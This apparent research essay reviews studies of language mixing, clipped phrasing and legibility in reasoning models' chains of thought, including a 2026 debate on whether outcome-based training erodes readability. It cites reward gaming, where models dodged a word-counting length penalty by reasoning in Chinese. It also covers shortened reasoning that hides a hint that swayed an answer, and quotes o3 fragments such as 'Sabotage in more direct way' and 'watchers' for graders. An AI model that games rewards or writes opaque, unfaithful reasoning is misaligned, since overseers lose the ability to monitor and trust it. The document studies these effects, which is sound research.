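Li and colleagues studied a case closer to mixing. They tested successive checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was distilled (trained to imitate a larger model's responses) and then trained with GRPO. On English problems, the share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Until step 800, mixed responses also scored higher than single-language ones, for example 0.66 against 0.41 at step 600, so GRPO would have reinforced them.

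At step 1,200, however, the single-language responses scored higher, 0.61 against 0.56, yet mixing later reached 100%. The sample was probably small, because every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests as few as 64 responses per checkpoint. A quarter of the responses were mixed at the start, which is odd because two larger distilled models in the same paper never switched languages on English questions. The result gives some reason to suspect that reward drives mixing, but doesn't establish it.

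### DeepSeek's repair and its cost

For R1, DeepSeek followed the fine-tuning on readable examples with a language consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

A chain of thought with 1,900 of its 2,000 words in the target language gets a language-consistency reward of 0.95. The lost 0.05 is small next to the reward of 1 for a right answer, but it can have a large effect because GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group. If all 16 rollouts in a group are correct, 15 are entirely in the target language, and one is 95% in it, dividing by the small standard deviation gives the mixed rollout an advantage of −3.87. It would get the same advantage for being the only wrong answer among 16. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the 0.05 hardly matters. The language-consistency reward should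 therefore have the most effect on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward by training a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it for 5,000 steps. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward and held steady with it. The decline was moderate, since the scale of DeepSeek's chart only runs from about 0.86 to 1.00. The two versions did about equally well on AIME, a math benchmark, but the version with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people prefer reasoning they can read.

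The test is good evidence that the reward prevents drift in a model of this kind, but weaker evidence that consistency harms performance. DeepSeek shows one training run for each version, and a small gap on one of two benchmarks could be chance. R1 is also almost a hundred times as large as the model in the test, and a larger model might lose more or less performance by keeping to one language. The tested model was already consistent at the start because DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language reasoning out of the fine-tuning data, so the result doesn't show what the reward would have done to R1-Zero once it had trained for thousands of steps without it.

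Li and colleagues cite the lower score as a sign that mixing helps. But a reward can lower accuracy even if the behaviour it suppresses is useless, because it gives training a second goal. The programming score may also have fallen because reasoning about code needs English keywords and library names. If the word counter treats these as English, a model reasoning in Chinese loses reward for words it can't avoid. DeepSeek could have separated these explanations by training a third version with a reward of the same size for some harmless feature, such as paragraph length.

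Park and colleagues tried the same reward on Llama in Ukrainian and Korean. The reward almost completely prevented the switch to English, but accuracy was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than without it. This drop was much larger than in DeepSeek's test, probably because the reward kept Llama reasoning in languages it was bad at.

Despite the repair, DeepSeek still often saw R1 mix languages in the second stage of its reinforcement learning, especially when the prompts involved several languages. The 2025 preprint of *Think Natively* reports a test of R1-0528, a later version of R1, on mathematics problems in ten languages. Only 50% of the model's responses were entirely in the language of the question, ranging from 14% in Vietnamese to 73% in English. Its accuracy was between 69% and 74% in every language, and slightly higher in Vietnamese than in English. At least for this model, accuracy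 depended little on keeping to the language of the question.

### What happens when researchers control the language

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied mixing in 15 languages, 18 school and university subjects, and logic puzzles at seven levels of difficulty. They identified the language of each line of reasoning and averaged the shares over all the responses in a test. They then measured how mixed the result was by its entropy, which is zero if everything is in one language and grows as the shares become more even. In their example, half of the lines are English, 20% are French and 30% are Chinese. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

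H = −(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.35 + 0.32 + 0.36 = 1.03

The maximum for three languages is 1.10. A test with 90% English lines and 10% Chinese would score 0.33.

Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and it generally increased with difficulty. For a distilled version of R1 with 70 billion parameters, the language entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. With only two languages, an entropy of 0.39 would mean that about 13% of the lines were in the less common one.

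The measure has two weaknesses. It averages over responses before calculating the entropy, so a test in which half of the responses are entirely French and half entirely English scores 0.69, although no response mixes languages. It also works line by line, so it can miss single foreign words, which were most of the mixing that Li and colleagues found in R1. The increase with difficulty is still believable, since they also found slightly more frequent switching in longer chains of thought, which harder problems tend to produce. But this doesn't mean that the models switch because it helps. They noticed that QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

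To test the effect on accuracy, Wang and colleagues blocked every token outside a chosen script while three distilled R1 models reasoned through the logic puzzles. The models could write their final answers in any script. When the questions were in Hindi, forcing the models to reason in Latin script, which mostly means English, raised accuracy by 44% to 115% of its original value. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese questions also rose when the models reasoned in Latin or Chinese script, and it was lowest when they had to reason in the question's own script.

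These large gains came from restricting the models to a single script they handled well. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script worked no better than allowing only one. For questions in English, French or Chinese, restricting the reasoning to the native script made little difference. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the choice of language matters, but it gives little reason to think that alternating between languages helps.

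Wang and colleagues also compared the written reasoning with the models' internal representations. They used the logit lens, a technique that shows which token each layer of a model would predict if it were the last layer. With Hindi questions, Latin script dominated nearly all the layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, and Hindi script appeared only in the final ones. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in the layers and in the text. The correlation between its share in the layers and its share in the text ranged from 0.72 to almost 1 across the models.

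This suggests that the models switch to English because they already process much of the problem in something close to English. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only seven levels of difficulty and any two quantities that both rise with difficulty will be correlated. The later layers also produce the text, so some agreement between the two is inevitable.

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether mixing Chinese and English helps. They gave QwQ-32B-Preview the Chinese version of MATH500 and blocked English tokens, so it had to reason entirely in Chinese. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems. On 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, however, the same restriction improved accuracy. The researchers think the model was better at this type of exam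 problem in Chinese but still tended to switch to English when allowed to.

Blocking tokens may also lower performance in itself, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The model had learned to write "undefined" in the middle of Chinese sentences; the English word takes one token, and each Chinese equivalent takes two. It also used English names such as "Cauchy" and ended its solutions with the English heading "Final Answer". If the model can't write any of these, it has to continue with words to which it assigned a lower probability, and its reasoning may go wrong even if English had no advantage for the mathematics.

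They also tested individual switches by comparing the result with and without a change of language at about 12,000 points in the model's MATH500 responses. The model had made some of these switches itself, and the researchers forced the others. Switching made no difference to the result in 80% of cases, turned a wrong answer into a right one in 10.5%, and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 9.2%. The last two figures are close, as they would be if switching only changed the course of the reasoning at random.

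Some switches might still be predictably useful. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity which switches would help, then used its predictions to force or block switches. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the exam questions. The standard deviations over five random splits of the data were 1.0 and 2.1, so the gains are promising but uncertain.

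### Training models to keep to one language

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reason well without mixing languages. In *Think Natively*, they trained a series of models called M-Thinker to reason in the language of the question. Their language reward was much stricter than DeepSeek's. If a language detector found any other language in the reasoning or the answer, the response scored −1, even if the answer was right. A correct response in the right language earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 1, depending on how closely its intermediate results matched those of a correct English solution by the same model.

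The 7-billion-parameter version started from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model in DeepSeek's test. The results below are averages over mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai:

| Training | Responses entirely in the question's language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 8.3% | 58.6% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 0.0% | 65.9% |
| Accuracy plus a small language reward | 76.0% | 56.6% |
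| M-Thinker, first round | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 98.3% | 63.7% |

Training for consistent language left M-Thinker less accurate than a model trained for accuracy alone, but better training closed most of the gap. After one round each, the difference was nearly 9 points, similar to the loss that Park and colleagues found. After a second round, M-Thinker kept almost completely to the language of the question and was 5 points more accurate than the original model. It was still 2 points less accurate than the model trained for accuracy alone, which had only one round of training.

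M-Thinker also casts doubt on Park and colleagues' claim that the loss of a language is largely irreversible. They based the claim on a distilled R1 model that lost still more of its Korean when they trained it further on Korean questions with a reward that ignored language. Zhang and colleagues started from models that almost never responded entirely in Korean. They raised the share to about 98% or more by rewarding such responses, so a different reward can reverse the loss.

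The consistency figures are probably too high. Human reviewers read 20 responses per language and found some mixing in 7% of responses from the 7-billion-parameter model and 29% from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. A detector that evaluates a response as a whole can miss a few foreign words, so a model can earn the reward while still mixing languages.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, reproduced M-Thinker and found that it exploited this weakness. Their method checks each line separately and changes the language gradually. They first fine-tuned a model on English reasoning with 30% of the lines translated into the target language. They then used GRPO with a small bonus for correct responses that had at least 10% of their lines in that language, and raised the requirement in stages to as much as 95%. The KL penalty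 slowed this change, so they replaced the reference model whenever the current model had moved too far from it.

With an 8-billion-parameter model and the same five languages, training for accuracy alone reached 40.0% on a set of mathematics problems, but the model almost never kept to the language of the question. Adding a simple language reward reduced accuracy to 31.8%. The gradual method reached 38.3%, with about 98% of lines in the right language. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the gradual method and training for accuracy alone both reached about 33%. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy from keeping to one language therefore comes from forcing the change too abruptly.

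### Why the results are compatible

Many of the apparent contradictions come from using "mixing" to describe both alternating between languages and switching to a different one. Park and colleagues' Llama switched almost completely from Ukrainian to English, and the *Think Natively* model rewarded only for accuracy did the same in five languages. Both models ignored the language of the question, but neither had to alternate between languages to improve. Their gains show the value of reasoning in a language the model handles well, as do the gains from forcing Hindi problems into Latin script.

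How much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in another language depends on how well it knows that language. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting models to reason in the language of the question: asking them to, and writing the first sentence of their reasoning in that language. On multiple-choice questions in Swahili, writing the first sentence instead of asking raised the share of Swahili in a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 7% to 76%, but accuracy fell from 21% to 4%. That is far below chance, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. A 70-billion-parameter model went from 6% to 90% Swahili, and its accuracy barely changed, from 63% to 62%. In Spanish, the larger model's accuracy rose from 68% to 79%.

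The timing of the restriction matters too. Li and colleagues prevented a model from using English after it had learned to rely on it, and accuracy fell. M-Thinker and the gradual method used thousands of examples to train models to manage without English. A model can depend on a habit after training even if it could have learned to reason equally well without it.

How a model mixes languages may also matter. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analysed more than 80,000 chains of thought. Correct answers were more common when the reasoning was mainly in English, when the switches preserved the meaning, and when the languages were more evenly mixed. Wrong answers were more common when switching was frequent. These are correlations, and a model may switch more because it is failing at a hard problem. But they fit Li and colleagues' finding that helpful and harmful switches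 nearly balance, since an average over all switches would hide any difference between good and bad ones.

This evidence suggests that mixing languages helped R1-Zero slightly at most. Its base model was strong in both Chinese and English, so it had much less to gain from switching than a small model struggling with Ukrainian. Any advantage would have to come from particular words or from a fresh start in the other language, and the tests of individual switches found little net gain from either. The direct test would be to retrain R1-Zero with a language-consistency reward from the first step and compare the two models on the same problems.

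## Does pressure to be brief explain the clipped phrasing?

Pressure to be brief is probably part of the reason why models drop small words, but it explains little about the other oddities. Many developers reward models for using fewer tokens. The best evidence for a link is DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty and whose reasoning becomes more clipped as it goes on. But some of V3.2's abbreviations take more tokens than the words they replace, so the penalty can't have selected them for being short.

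### How training rewards brevity

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning tends to make them longer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI saw this happen while training its model Kimi k1.5. The longer responses were more accurate, but they made training and use more costly, and the company thought that people often disliked so much deliberation. Its technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), gives the length reward that it added in response. The training program samples several responses to the same problem, finds the shortest and the longest, and calculates for each response i:

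λᵢ = 0.5 − (lengthᵢ − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response earns λ, whether positive or negative. A wrong one earns λ only if it is negative, and otherwise nothing. The program multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. If the responses to a problem range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the length rewards before weighting are:

| Length in tokens | If correct | If wrong |
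|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 4,000 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In this group, shortening a correct response by 100 tokens raises its reward by 0.0125. The increase depends only on how many tokens are cut, so the model gains as much by leaving out one 100-token check of its answer as by dropping 100 articles such as "the".

The pressure stays just as strong when responses get shorter, because the rule compares each response with the others in its group. If all of them are between 1,000 and 1,100 tokens long, the same saving of 100 tokens is worth a full point. Dropping small words could then decide which response scores higher. Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning early in training, so it first trained the model without the penalty and added it later.

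Other length rules put less pressure on wording than Kimi's does. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared Kimi's rule with two alternatives. Kimi's rule always favours "Dog before Fish" over "Dog is before Fish" when both lead to the right answer. ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed number of tokens and scores what is left, so a response that already fits gains nothing by being shorter. L1 states a target length in the prompt and subtracts reward for every token above or below it, so a response already under the target loses reward by dropping words.

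### Dividing by the length of the rollout

Even without a length reward, the *DeepSeekMath* version of GRPO treats short and long rollouts differently, because it divides by their length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. In the earlier example of 16 rollouts, the four correct ones had an advantage of 1.73 and the 12 wrong ones −0.58. Division by length turns these into the following push on each token:

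| | 1,000-token rollout | 4,000-token rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.00173 | +0.00043 |
| Wrong | −0.00058 | −0.00014 |

The bottom row can cancel the apparent incentive to write tersely in the top row. Suppose that eight of the 16 rollouts use clipped notes and take 1,000 tokens each, while the other eight use full sentences and take 2,000 each. In each group, two answers are correct and six are wrong. For the clipped rollouts, the pushes per token add up to (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58) / 1,000, which is zero apart from rounding, and the sum for the full sentences is also zero. Dividing by length therefore gives neither style an advantage on average if the two styles succeed equally often.

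Dividing by response length matters when length and success are related. If an attempt is likely to fail, a longer response spreads the penalty over more tokens. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO and with a corrected version that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. With standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. The correction limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter.

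In practice, dividing by length seems to make reasoning longer overall, so it is a poor explanation for clipped phrasing. Dividing by length is also widespread. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization they examined, and DeepSeek kept it in the training objective for V3.2.

### How DeepSeek V3.2's phrasing changes

DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning tasks with a reward for correct results, a reward for consistent language and a length penalty (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). The paper doesn't give their formulas. To see how the model writes, 1a3orn gave it puzzles about the order of events named after animals. A program can generate any number of these puzzles, so V3.2 had almost certainly not seen them before.

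Early in a chain of thought, V3.2 writes mostly complete sentences, with an occasional missing verb. Later it drops many more verbs, leaves out spaces and writes in short, informal fragments. 1a3orn measured the change with two admittedly crude counts. As the reasoning goes on, forms of "to be", such as "is" and "are", make up a smaller share of the words, and a larger share of punctuation marks have no space after them, as in "1,2,3,4". The decline in "to be" appears at different settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens.

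The subject matter may account for some of the clipped phrasing. A solver typically starts by restating the rules of a puzzle in sentences, then tries out one ordering after another in lists. Most people would also use fewer verbs in the second part. A fairer test would compare passages that do the same job, such as checking a single ordering, from early and late in the same chain of thought.

A length penalty also doesn't obviously predict that phrasing will become more clipped over a chain of thought. Leaving out "is" saves as much in the first line as in the last, so pressure on total length should make the whole chain terse. The change may be gradual because language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so a few clipped lines would make the next line more likely to be clipped.

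An exploratory experiment in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) gives this idea some support. The researchers took ten histories of reasoning by a DeepSeek model, prepared versions in different styles, and had the model carry on from each. Compared with a baseline version labelled "clean", the median length of the new reasoning changed as follows:

| Style of the earlier reasoning | Change in length of later reasoning |
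|---|---|
| Relaxed prose | −24.5% |
| Compact full sentences | −27.0% |
| Telegraphic notes | −30.1% |
| Extremely telegraphic notes | −37.4% |

The model answered every question correctly in all four styles, so the terser notes did no visible harm. But relaxed prose produced most of the reduction in length, and the uncertainty ranges for the four styles overlap. Only six of the 30 sets of continuations became steadily shorter from one style to the next. The styles differed in length and wording as well as grammar. The researchers measured the length of the later reasoning but not how clipped it was, so it may have been shorter because it had less content.

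V3.2 may also have learned some of its clipped phrasing from other models. Before the final reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on text written by several specialist models. Those models had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning, and one of them could have developed the phrasing then.

### What the abbreviations cost

If the length penalty had led V3.2 to develop an efficient code, the code should use fewer tokens than plain English. While solving one puzzle, V3.2 gave the animals shorter names, apparently to save space. 1a3orn ran the names through a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens:

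| Full name | Tokens | Short name | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

A model's output length is counted in tokens, not letters, and none of these four abbreviations saves a token. Two of them use one more than the full spelling. Tokenisers typically give common strings a token of their own and split rare ones into pieces, so "Dg" takes more tokens than the more common "Dog".

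The list of short names takes tokens to write, so it is worthwhile only if it makes later text shorter. 1a3orn counted 92 tokens in a later passage that used the abbreviations. Spelling out the shortened words, with no other changes, reduced the count to 89, so the abbreviations had made the passage about 3% longer.

This is good evidence against the idea that V3.2 was inventing a compact language to satisfy the length penalty. The penalty doesn't favor "Ct" over "Cat", and it discourages "Dg". 1a3orn argues instead that the model copied its shorthand from people's notes, where writing fewer letters saves effort.

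But the comparison tests only the abbreviations. The 89-token version still had the clipped grammar of the original, and leaving out an "is" or a "the" normally saves a token. Missing spaces are harder to judge. Many tokenisers include the space before a word in that word's token, so deleting it saves nothing, but they often treat a space before a digit as a separate token. "1,2,3,4" may therefore use fewer tokens than "1, 2, 3, 4". The result also comes from a single passage, in which the difference was three tokens.

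A length penalty could still favour note-taking as a whole, including abbreviations that waste tokens. Suppose that a solution takes 5,000 tokens in full sentences. The same solution in note form leaves out 800 small words of one token each, but uses 150 abbreviations that each take an extra token, so it is 650 tokens shorter. If the responses in the group differ in length by up to 4,000 tokens, Kimi's rule gives the notes a length reward 0.16 higher than the full sentences, before weighting. GRPO then makes every token in that response more probable, including the wasteful abbreviations.

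In principle, further training should remove those abbreviations, because a response with "Dog" in place of "Dg" would use fewer tokens. But each replacement would be worth only 0.00025 in this group, far less than the reward for a right answer. If the base model learned from notes in which people both dropped verbs and shortened names, it would tend to do both together, and the shortened names could then persist for a long time even though they waste tokens.

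### What happens when models have to write less

Developers can test this explanation by changing the length pressure and observing what the model leaves out. A very simple penalty appears in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), whose main subject is a different way of shortening reasoning. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, using GRPO with this reward:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × number of tokens

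After 50 training steps, the average response to a grade-school arithmetic problem had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the length penalty fell by more than accuracy did. Dropping articles and verbs could hardly remove more than 60% of the text, so the model must have left out some of the working.

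*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes training that greatly shortened a 4-billion-parameter model's responses from an initial 3,700 tokens. As the responses got shorter, the passages that the researchers' method identified as useful made up a growing share of the text. The training was therefore removing padding, but the measure doesn't show whether it removed whole sentences or just words like "the".

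Lewis-Lim and colleagues varied the type of length pressure. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, and some of the resulting chains of thought were about 75% shorter. They tested whether a chain of thought helps another model predict answers to related questions, and whether it shows that a hint in the prompt changed the answer. Neither test measures legibility, which is how easily a person can follow the text.

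The lines quoted from the shortened reasoning are nonetheless ordinary English, such as "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". But the shortened reasoning sometimes omitted content. In one test, the prompt for a medical question included a misleading remark about what other doctors believed. Among responses in which Qwen3-8B gave the suggested wrong answer, the second model judged that the reasoning had ignored the remark in 6% of cases before training and 40% after L1 training with a target of 512 tokens.

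These results suggest that a model under pressure to be brief can leave out steps and reasons while keeping its grammar. They don't show that clipped phrasing is rare in such models, because the quotations were chosen to illustrate something else. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much the style could change. A simple way to measure how common clipped phrasing is would be to count verbs and articles in the same outputs. If length pressure causes it, it should be most common in the models trained with Kimi's rule, which never stops rewarding shorter text.

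DeepSeek has also released V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant trained with a reduced length penalty, which would make a useful comparison. DeepSeek (2025) warned users at its launch that it needs more tokens. If the penalty makes V3.2 drop its verbs, Speciale should drop fewer of them on the same animal puzzles. A difference would not be conclusive, because DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and added material and rewards for mathematical proofs. To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers would have to train two copies of one checkpoint, changing only the length penalty.

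### Clipped proofs from the mathematical olympiad

Clipped phrasing also appears outside chains of thought. In July 2025, OpenAI published an experimental model's solutions to problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Readers noticed that the proofs were unusually concise and that most of their sentences were grammatically incomplete. Some thought the proofs resembled reasoning samples OpenAI had published a few months earlier.

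These proofs were final answers, so a penalty on the length of the reasoning may not have applied to them. The model may have carried the style over from its chain of thought because OpenAI had not yet trained it to write answers that look good to users. One reader who had often asked o3 for proofs found that o3's looked very different from these, which fits this explanation because o3 was a finished product. The system that graded proofs during training may also have accepted terse proofs or even scored them higher, in which case a model could learn clipped phrasing without any penalty for using more tokens. We can't tell from the proofs alone which explanation is right.

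### Whether brevity explains the other oddities

A length penalty can't have caused R1-Zero's language mixing, because its training didn't include one.

In other models, pressure to be brief might encourage switching languages. A foreign word can take fewer tokens, as "undefined" did when QwQ-32B-Preview reasoned in Chinese. A badly designed length penalty can have a much larger effect. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which the penalty counted words, and the models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. This probably worked because written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces can count a whole sentence as one word.

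A length penalty would favour some of o3's phrasing. "Sabotage in more direct way" leaves out an "a" and is still easy to understand. But replacing "think" with "marinade" saves no tokens if "think" is a single token, as it is in common tokenisers. Using "watchers" for "graders" doesn't save any either.

Pressure to be brief doesn't explain o3's long repetitions of "disclaim" and "illusions". OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for o3, so outsiders don't know whether they included a length penalty. A penalty would have lowered the model's reward for these repetitions, and without one there was no explicit pressure on length to explain any of o3's wording.

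## Does reasoning stay readable only if training rewards readability?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, so reasoning may become odd simply because training gives the model no incentive to write readably. Experiments from before reasoning models existed show that language can drift quickly under these conditions, and o3's vocabulary changed during such training. It is much less clear that drift is the normal result. Many reasoning models write fairly ordinary English, and outsiders rarely know whether their developers trained them to do so.

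Suppose a model began to write "watchers" in place of "graders", and also understood the word that way when reading its own reasoning. It would reach the same answers and earn the same rewards. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't preserve a word's usual meaning if the model changes how it writes and reads the word together. Such rewards don't push the meaning to change either, so something else, such as chance, has to start the drift. A model that starts out writing clear English might continue to do so.

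### Earlier experiments with agents that talk to each other

Language drift appeared years before reasoning models. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained small neural networks to bargain over books, hats and balls. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. One network then practised against another, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for the value of the items it won. When the researchers updated both networks, the messages diverged from human language. So they froze one, and after every four reinforcement learning updates to the other, they made one update that trained it to imitate the human dialogues.

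Even with both precautions, the trained network became slightly worse at predicting what people write. Its perplexity on human messages, where lower is better, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, chose a task that let them measure the drift directly. One network translated French captions into English, and another translated that English into German. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption, so the English in the middle went unscored. The researchers then added a reward for plausible English, as judged by a separate language model (LM):

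reward = log P(correct German | English message) + β × log P_LM(English message)

A further version of the training also rewarded English that matched the photograph the caption described. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation (higher is better).

| Further training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
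| Both networks, scored on the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| The same, plus a reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| The same, plus a reward for matching the photograph | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The English score fell by more than half when nothing in training rewarded the English. The German could improve without this drift. Training only the second network produced about three quarters of the gain in German and left the English unchanged, and the versions that kept the English closer to normal had the best German.

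A reward for plausible English also doesn't guarantee that words keep their meanings. In an example from Lee and colleagues, two networks could learn to use "democracy is a political system", a good English sentence, as code for a message about two elephants and a lion. The researchers added the photographs to rule out such codes. With the plausibility reward alone, word frequencies still differed from those of ordinary English, and the photographs brought them closer. o3's use of "watchers" raises the same problem, because the word appears in sentences that would pass a fluency check.

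Lee and colleagues had to limit the length of the English messages because the first network had no incentive to stop and tended to repeat the same token, a pattern that may be familiar from o3.

A reasoning model resembles these pairs in that it both writes and reads its chain of thought, and each update changes both abilities together. Lewis and colleagues saw their networks diverge from human language under the same condition. But the networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and Lee and colleagues had moved theirs from TED talks to photo captions, which may have made their English easier to change. A large language model has learned far more English, and its use of the language may be harder to change. These experiments show that drift can happen when training rewards only the outcome, but not how often it happens in models like o3.

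### The 2026 dispute

In 2026 Schoen debated this question at length with 1a3orn and nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer on language models. Schoen claims that outcome-based reinforcement learning will by default change what some words mean, and will produce compressed text where developers penalise length. When a company's model suddenly reasons in tidy, assistant-like English, Schoen suspects that the company trained the reasoning to look that way. Schoen does not claim that models invent new languages or that o3's long repetitions are normal, and thinks that easy remedies probably exist.

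nostalgebraist and 1a3orn don't claim that readable English is the default. They think there is little evidence about what makes reasoning readable, and that rewarding right answers leaves its style largely open. The style would then depend on messy details of the training and on where the model started. 1a3orn puts particular weight on midtraining, a stage before reinforcement learning in which developers train a model on selected text, often including the reasoning of earlier models.

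Schoen's best evidence is the checkpoint study OpenAI published, in which o3's word use changed before any safety training. nostalgebraist accepts this but considers o3 an outlier, finding even these early samples much harder to read than the reasoning of any other developer's model. 1a3orn adds that GPT-5's odd words shouldn't count as a second case, since OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 partly on o3's reasoning.

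Both sides cite R1-Zero, which was trained without any reward for readable reasoning and whose reasoning was hard to read. Schoen sees this as the loss of readability that the hypothesis predicts. nostalgebraist replies that R1-Zero was trained with about the simplest recipe possible, yet its reasoning was still more readable than o3's. He argues that if o3 were typical of models whose developers leave the reasoning alone, R1-Zero's reasoning should have been more like o3's. Schoen answers that the claim is about whether drift occurs, not how large it is. That is fair, but R1-Zero's main reported fault was mixing languages, which is different from changing what words mean, so it gives little direct support to Schoen's claim about meaning.

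Schoen and nostalgebraist also disagree about measurements by Arun Jose, a researcher who posts as Jozdien. Jose scored several models' reasoning for illegibility, with higher scores meaning harder to read. R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78 and the smaller models distilled from R1 about 3.3. Schoen takes this as evidence that illegible reasoning isn't unique to OpenAI's models. nostalgebraist doubts R1's score and points out that, if it is right, all of DeepSeek's work on R1's readability lowered the score by only 0.29.

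nostalgebraist later repeated the experiment with a copy of R1 hosted by a different company. The reasoning was much less illegible, and the model also got many more answers right. The same model should not become much more accurate just because someone else runs it, so the original host had probably been serving a faulty version. Schoen had earlier argued that Jose's own follow-up ruled this explanation out, but the new run makes it plausible again, at least for R1.

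Many other models seem to have readable reasoning. nostalgebraist lists Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and several others, some more capable than o3 and some probably trained with more reinforcement learning. 1a3orn read hundreds of chains of thought from openly available models and found nothing like o3's broken passages. Schoen replies that outsiders don't know what Google or xAI did to their models' reasoning, and that Gemini and Grok are therefore not evidence for either side.

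A model that reads well could still use a few words in private senses, as o3 does with "watchers". nostalgebraist and 1a3orn have good evidence that o3's level of oddity is unusual. They have much less evidence that meanings stay fixed in other models, and Schoen's evidence that meanings change covers only one model.

### Does Schoen's view rule anything out?

nostalgebraist's main objection is that Schoen's view seems compatible with any observation. If a model's reasoning is unreadable, that supports the view. If it is readable, the developer must have applied some pressure that nobody outside can see. R1 had appeared in both roles: Schoen cited Jose's results as a sign that its reasoning was illegible, and when nostalgebraist said that R1 was usually quite readable, Schoen pointed to DeepSeek's countermeasures. Schoen sees no contradiction, because countermeasures can reduce a problem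 without removing it, and asked in turn what evidence would change the other side's mind.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little a readable model of unknown history can settle. Suppose that 80% of models had some training that acted on their reasoning, and that such training always makes reasoning readable. If drift is the default, say that 10% of the remaining models stay readable anyway. If a good start is usually enough, say that 70% do. Then:

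P(readable, if drift is the default) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(readable, if a good start is enough) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94

Each readable model then raises the odds in favour of a good start by a factor of 0.94 / 0.82, or about 1.15. Ten independent models would raise them by a factor of about 4, but the models aren't independent, because developers train on text from one another's models. A single readable model known to have had no training on its reasoning would raise the odds by a factor of 0.7 / 0.1, or 7.

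A model that kept its vocabulary intact through long outcome-based training, with no pressure on its reasoning from any source, would contradict Schoen's view. However, a released model trained without any such pressure is hard to find.

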